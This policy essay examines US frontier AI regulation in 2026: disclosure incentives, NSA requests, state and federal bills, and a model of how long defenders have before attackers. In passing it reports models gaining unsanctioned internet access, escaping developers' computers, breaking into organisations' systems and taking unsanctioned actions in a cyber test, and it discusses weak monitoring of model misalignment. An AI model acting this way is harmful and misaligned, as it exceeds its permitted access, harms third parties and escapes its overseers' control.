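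The NSA's request may change how developers weigh disclosing their next discovery. The June order had already restricted use by Anthropic's foreign employees, so keeping a model internal did not fully protect a developer from restrictions. Now officials have also reportedly tried to stop a line of internal research, which they apparently knew about because the companies told them. A developer that wants to avoid such a request could choose not to test for an ability it would have to report. Officials can make this less likely by rarely asking companies to stop research and by helping those that come forward, for instance by warning affected users quickly.

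### What developers have admitted

OpenAI itself published some of the most damaging evidence about its research. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI then cut off live internet access during frontier training, built a system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order, and introduced a review before a model moves from research to use by staff. A company trying to avoid attention would have had good reason not to disclose the pause, since no customer was waiting for an explanation.

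Developers also disclosed several failures during testing. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI reached the live internet during evaluations in July and August, according to Last Week in AI. Anthropic admitted that its systems had broken into computers at three organisations. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in late August OpenAI acknowledged it could have reacted sooner to prevent the Hugging Face break-in. UK AISI, a government tester, disclosed that agents in one of its own cyber tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

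Disclosures of break-ins are weaker evidence of candour than OpenAI's disclosure of its training pause, because the victims might have gone public anyway. But these disclosures brought political and legal pressure. The Hugging Face break-in led to a bill in Congress for an AI "kill switch", and 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records. If fear of new restrictions strongly discouraged disclosure, we would expect companies to have said less after that reaction, but OpenAI went on to publish its account of the September pause.

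The companies had other reasons to be open. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, so both had to worry about investors suing over hidden risks. A company may also expect officials to punish it more for concealing a failure than for the failure itself.

An honest disclosure can still omit the most important information. In October the evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (pursuing goals their developers didn't intend). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, not because of the company's safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

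METR saw examples that Anthropic left out of its public report, and they led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic deserves credit for showing unflattering material to a critic that could publish its conclusions, but someone who read only the public report would have trusted the monitoring too much. METR's review doesn't show that Anthropic withheld the examples to avoid a ban. A company might also withhold such examples to protect trade secrets or to avoid teaching people how to evade its monitors.

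### How much should stay confidential?

Secrecy is most justified when publication would help attackers faster than it helps defenders. A bank can't replace all its encryption in a week, so publishing a working method of breaking it could do great harm. Officials who get a threat report early can warn a victim before the attacker knows anyone has noticed. A developer may also tell a small group of officials about a weakness that it would never describe in a system card.

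But officials have interests of their own. The NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American systems, so it could gain from keeping a weakness secret even after most users have had time to fix it. A company may likewise call something a security matter because it is embarrassing. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the secrecy is due to these motives or a real danger, and they can't correct a mistake in a test they have never seen. In the H5N1 case, an open debate with health experts helped the board change its mind.

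METR's review suggests that an independent group can preserve some of the benefits of both secrecy and disclosure by examining confidential evidence and publishing its verdict, including whether that evidence changed its view. For the encryption findings, cryptographers with no stake in the companies or the NSA could check the methods privately and report how urgent the threat is. This would have been particularly useful on 2 December, when the government's two notices gave different impressions.

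There may be good reason to keep the methods secret for years. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish changing their own systems by mid-2027, but other organisations may take much longer, and a spy who has stored old encrypted messages could still use the methods to read them. These risks are a weaker reason to withhold the dates of the discoveries or the terms of the NSA's request. The companies have not promised to publish the methods, dates or terms later.

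## Would a law work better than case-by-case deals?

A well-designed law would probably work better than the deals of June 2026, because officials would have to give reasons for restricting a model and defend them in court. Anthropic and OpenAI both want a law, but they disagree about whether it should let officials stop a release. By early December, Congress had passed none of the bills that would settle that question.

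### What the two developers want

On 10 June, two days before the export-control order, Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework*. Under this plan, developers would test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. An independent evaluator would review the results. A government agency could then act in four situations:

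- The developer hasn't completed and published the required reports.
- The evaluator is unqualified or has a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards in place.

The agency could seek fines, a ban on further releases or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Anthropic also lists ways to restrain the agency. Congress could make it go to court for each penalty. In emergencies, the agency could impose temporary restrictions, which would lapse unless a judge upheld them. Congress could also forbid the agency from acting on its own view of the risk. That rule would have ruled out the June order, since a jailbreak report from Amazon isn't one of the four situations. But it would make the government depend on outside evaluators, and Anthropic admits that a mature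 evaluation industry doesn't exist yet.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to lock in its dominance. Anthropic's plan would cover only developers that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on research, so small companies would be exempt. But a fast-growing rival would still face the full cost of complying just as it caught up.

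OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) proposes that CAISI evaluate the most capable models before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a launch, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. After the GPT-5.6 preview, OpenAI's Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, asked for "a consistent and repeatable approach" to testing.

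Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology criticised OpenAI's plan line by line. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) argues that an evaluator with no power to withhold permission isn't really a gate. Publicity and lawsuits may be enough for most harms, but they can't undo a catastrophe. Khan also objects that automatic release at the deadline makes the system weakest when CAISI is busiest, and suggests a limited extension instead. This would be a better rule, as long as the law allowed only one extension. Otherwise an underfunded agency could delay models indefinitely by being slow.

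### Voluntary cooperation, or a ban

Trump opposes a new federal AI law, and Sacks worried that even a voluntary review could turn into licensing. Requiring formal approval would give officials great power over a company whose revenue depends on it. The James Madison Institute warns that an administration could use that power to extract concessions, including limits on speech. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, warns that large companies could gain control of the approval process and that only a few models would be approved.

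These are good arguments against a badly written licensing law, but they apply at least as well to the informal system. OpenAI needed the goodwill of officials in June and had no published rules to cite if they asked for too much. The DeepLearning.AI article itself concludes that if governments intervene, they should follow a predictable process.

Others think release is the wrong stage to control. A review before launch doesn't stop a model from escaping its developer's computers, as two OpenAI models did in July. Senator Sanders and Representative Casar would therefore ban building superintelligent AI. Anthropic partly agrees. In its 4 June essay, it wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, but the Center for AI Safety notes that Anthropic wouldn't pause alone, for fear of letting the least cautious developers catch up. A US ban would solve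 this problem among American companies, but Chinese companies could still catch up.

### The legal case against informal pressure

A company has to know what officials require before it can satisfy them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, argued that nobody knew what the requirements were, including the administration. PYMNTS quoted Saif Khan, a technology adviser under Biden, calling the system "almost vibes-based".

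Without a published standard, it is also hard to show that officials have treated two companies differently. Officials may have had good reasons for treating GPT-5.6's jailbreaks more leniently than Fable 5's, but they never had to state those reasons. The Center for American Progress points out that a president could hold back one company's model while clearing a model from a competitor in which the president's family had invested.

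Officials also have a reason to prefer requests to formal decisions, since a company can't easily appeal a request. Just Security argued that courts would quickly stop a mandatory permit system with no basis in statute. But if a company agrees to wait, it doesn't bring the case that a court would need in order to intervene.

The First Amendment limits some informal pressure. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the gun-rights group accused New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, of telling executives at the insurer Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that, if the accusation was true, she had violated the group's right to free speech. An official can criticise a speaker and try to persuade others to do the same, but can't threaten companies to punish or suppress speech.

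A developer could probably show that it felt threatened in June 2026, given what had just happened to Anthropic. It would be harder to show that officials were trying to suppress speech, because they were apparently worried about hacking. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that source code is protected speech, but that doesn't settle whether access to a model is protected too. *Vullo* would matter much more if officials demanded that a model give friendlier answers about the president, the kind of secret condition the Center for American Progress fears.

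Winning on the principle may not bring compensation either. In 2025 an appeals court found Vullo immune from the group's claim for damages. Customers would find it even harder to sue. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected a suit over officials' pressure on social media companies because the plaintiffs couldn't trace their own losses to that pressure. A business left out of the GPT-5.6 preview would face the same problem, since OpenAI might have left it out anyway.

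### Can a law keep up?

Defenders of case-by-case deals can reply that AI changes faster than Congress acts. A 2022 law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents, but according to Khan, officials still hadn't decided as of June 2026 which incidents count. AI regulators would have to define harder terms, such as "loss of control", which has no agreed test. To change a rule, they would normally have to publish the proposed change and consider comments on it.

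A computing threshold set in law can go out of date. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times Anthropic's proposed threshold. DeepSeek-V3 matched the best models of its time with about a thirtieth of the bill's threshold. Anthropic expects that dangerous models may need less computing power over time, but the bill's sponsors mention only a power to raise the threshold, so the law would cover fewer models.

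Some problems also need a quick, private response. If a developer discovers how to break a widely used form of encryption, a public hearing could alert attackers before anyone has fixed it. A law can provide for this by setting ordinary standards slowly but letting officials issue short emergency orders, which they should still have to justify at a hearing afterwards.

### What three states already require

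The frontier-model laws in California, New York and Illinois all concentrate on disclosure. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) gives the dates and penalties for New York's law, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the audits in Illinois's.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Start of 2027 |
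| Public safety framework | Required | Required | Required |
| Reports of serious incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Required |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Official approval before release | Not required | Not required | Not required |

New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation. A company that earns more than that in an hour might accept the fine, but it would also have to explain the violation to customers and investors.

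These duties affect a release less directly than an approval requirement would. California requires a developer to publish a report on a new model by the time it launches, so a late report like Google's for Gemini 2.5 Pro could now break the law. But a developer that publishes an alarming report on time can still launch. In Illinois, an auditor will check whether a company follows its own safety framework, perhaps months after a model is released.

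New York came closest to controlling releases. The bill its legislature passed in 2025 would have prohibited a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this prohibition and brought the law closer to California's.

### The federal proposals

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes its main requirements as transparency, incident reports, whistleblower protection and independent verification. On 23 July the two introduced the frontier-model part separately as the FRONTIER Act and added a power to issue emergency orders. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in House committees.

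In the Senate, majority leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating their own bill in September but had published no text. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that the bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes and let the government block unsafe ones. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the senators were also discussing whether the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps.

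| | Great American AI Act | FRONTIER Act | Senate talks | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Discussion draft, June | In House committees since July | No published text as of September | Proposed in September; not law |
| What triggers a restriction | No emergency power to restrict a model | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | A finding that a model is unsafe | Abilities that match or exceed people's across a broad range of tasks |
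| Who decides | The developer | The commerce secretary | The government; its exact powers are unsettled | A new agency, and prosecutors |
| Time limit | None needed | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 for a final one | None reported | None reported |
| Right of appeal | None needed | A fast hearing, then federal court | Federal court | A defence at trial; no separate appeal reported |

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed another emergency power in the AI Kill Switch Act. The Homeland Security Department could order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026)). Congress would have to reconcile this with the FRONTIER Act, which makes the commerce secretary's orders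 the only way the federal government can restrict a model over an imminent catastrophe.

All of these bills will expire if the current Congress doesn't pass them before it ends on 3 January 2027. Supporters would then have to introduce them again.

The sponsors also have to decide what happens to state laws. The June draft would have overridden state rules on AI development for three years. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the draft the best federal safety framework proposed so far but thought overriding the states made it harmful on balance. The FRONTIER Act overrides a narrower set of state rules, but its sponsors still target the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

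In September a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund asked senators to let states go beyond any federal minimum. In its letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the coalition also asked for mandatory independent audits and for safety standards set by the government. OpenAI, by contrast, wants a complete federal system to replace state rules on the same risks.

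Khan warns of a gap if Congress cancels state laws before the federal system works. Under *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), officials would first have up to 180 days to write the licensing rules. The largest developers would not have to hire a licensed verifier until at least a year after the government licensed the first one. Congress could avoid the gap by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement begins.

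### Would the FRONTIER Act have stopped the June order?

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must also be present or impending before the commerce secretary can issue an order. On the public evidence, the Amazon jailbreak fell far short of that threshold, since weaker models could produce the same exploit.

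Under the bill, Commerce Secretary Lutnick could still have tried to shut down Fable 5 with a provisional order. Such an order needs only a preliminary finding, and the secretary can skip the usual warning if the danger is too urgent. It can last 45 days, whereas Anthropic lost Fable 5 for 18. The shutdown could therefore have been just as sudden, and Lutnick would again have made the decision.

But Lutnick would have had to state the basis for the order and the conditions for ending it. Anthropic wouldn't have had to work out what had prompted the order, and could have demanded a fast hearing where Lutnick had to justify it. Congress would also have received a copy. If officials thought a China-linked group had used Mythos, they would have had to make that case, at least in private. They might instead have kept using export controls by citing foreign espionage rather than an imminent catastrophe,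 so Congress would also need to block that use of export controls if it wanted the new safeguards to apply.

The bill wouldn't prevent another request like the one to OpenAI, and it might even strengthen officials' hand. Provisional and final orders in a row could keep a model off the market for 135 days before the secretary had to renew the restriction. In the earlier worked example, a developer facing a 25% chance of an 18-day order would accept up to 12 days of delay. If the order would last 135 days and the lasting damage stayed at 30 days of revenue, a chance of only about 7% would have the same effect:

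0.073 × (135 + 30) ≈ 12 days.

Congress could make this pressure easier to see by requiring officials to record every request to delay a model and report it to a committee. The Center for American Progress also wants Congress to be able to override restrictions. An override would add a check, but probably a slow one, since Congress rarely acts within 45 days.

### Do restrictions only hold back defenders?

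When the government lifted the June controls, Danny Jenkins, head of the security company ThreatLocker, told Nextgov that the controls had restricted only organisations that "desperately need to test their systems and code". On this view, attackers will soon get an equally good open-weight model, so delaying a release gives defenders less time to prepare. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) adds that limits on US releases could help Chinese rivals win customers abroad.

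There seems to be no published estimate of the open-weight lag in months for cyber ability, but some 2026 results give a rough idea. In its July report, CAISI rated the open-weight GLM-5.2 about level with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in early February. That suggests a lag of about five months at most. There was no lag on the simple tasks in Amazon's report, which Kimi K2.7 could already do. The lag may be longer for the most advanced abilities. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to match Mythos within 6 to 12 months.

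This example compares a lag of 150 days, close to the GLM-5.2 result, with an invented short lag of 20 days. A US model is ready on day 0. Without a review, everyone gets it that day. With a review, the public gets it on day 30. Attackers can use it only if its safeguards fail, and otherwise have to wait for the open-weight model. The table shows how many days defenders have the ability before attackers do. A negative number means attackers get it first.

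| | 20-day lag, safeguards hold | 20-day lag, safeguards fail | 150-day lag, safeguards hold | 150-day lag, safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 20 | 0 | 150 | 0 |
| 30-day review; defenders also wait | −10 | −10 | 120 | 0 |
| 30-day review; defenders have access from day 0 | 20 | 20 | 150 | 30 |

Jenkins's objection holds for a review that makes defenders wait. With a short lag, attackers get the ability ten days before defenders do. With a long lag, defenders lose 30 days of their 150-day head start if the safeguards hold. If the safeguards fail, the review gives defenders no head start but delays attacks by 30 days.

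The objection fails if defenders can already use the model during the review. They are then never worse off than without a review, and they gain 20 or 30 days if the safeguards turn out to be weak. Trump's executive order allows a worse arrangement, in which trusted partners have to wait until the government's 30 days are over. The GPT-5.6 preview was better in this respect, because about 20 partners used the model while CAISI tested it. Most organisations still had to wait, but they also benefit if a partner such as a browser maker fixes software that everyone uses.

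Testing can also improve the safeguards. Suppose the lag is 150 days and the safeguards have a 60% chance of holding. Without a review, defenders can expect a head start of 0.60 × 150 = 90 days. A 30-day review makes up for the delay only if it raises that chance to at least 75%, since 0.75 × 120 = 90. That is a large improvement to expect from one month of testing, but it's possible if testers find a universal jailbreak and the developer can fix the underlying weakness. With a 20-day lag, no improvement would be enough, because attackers could use the open-weight model before the review ended.

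The example assumes that a review doesn't affect when the open-weight model arrives. If that model is trained partly on the US model's answers, a later US release could delay the open-weight model too, which would make the review more useful. The example also leaves out the US developer's lost sales, which could reach 30 days of revenue if the review couldn't overlap with its own testing.

Long restrictions are much harder to defend. If the open-weight lag is 150 days, an emergency order that kept a model from defenders for 135 days would leave them only 15 days to prepare. An official who wants to restrict a model for that long should have to show that the lag is even longer, or give defenders access in the meantime.
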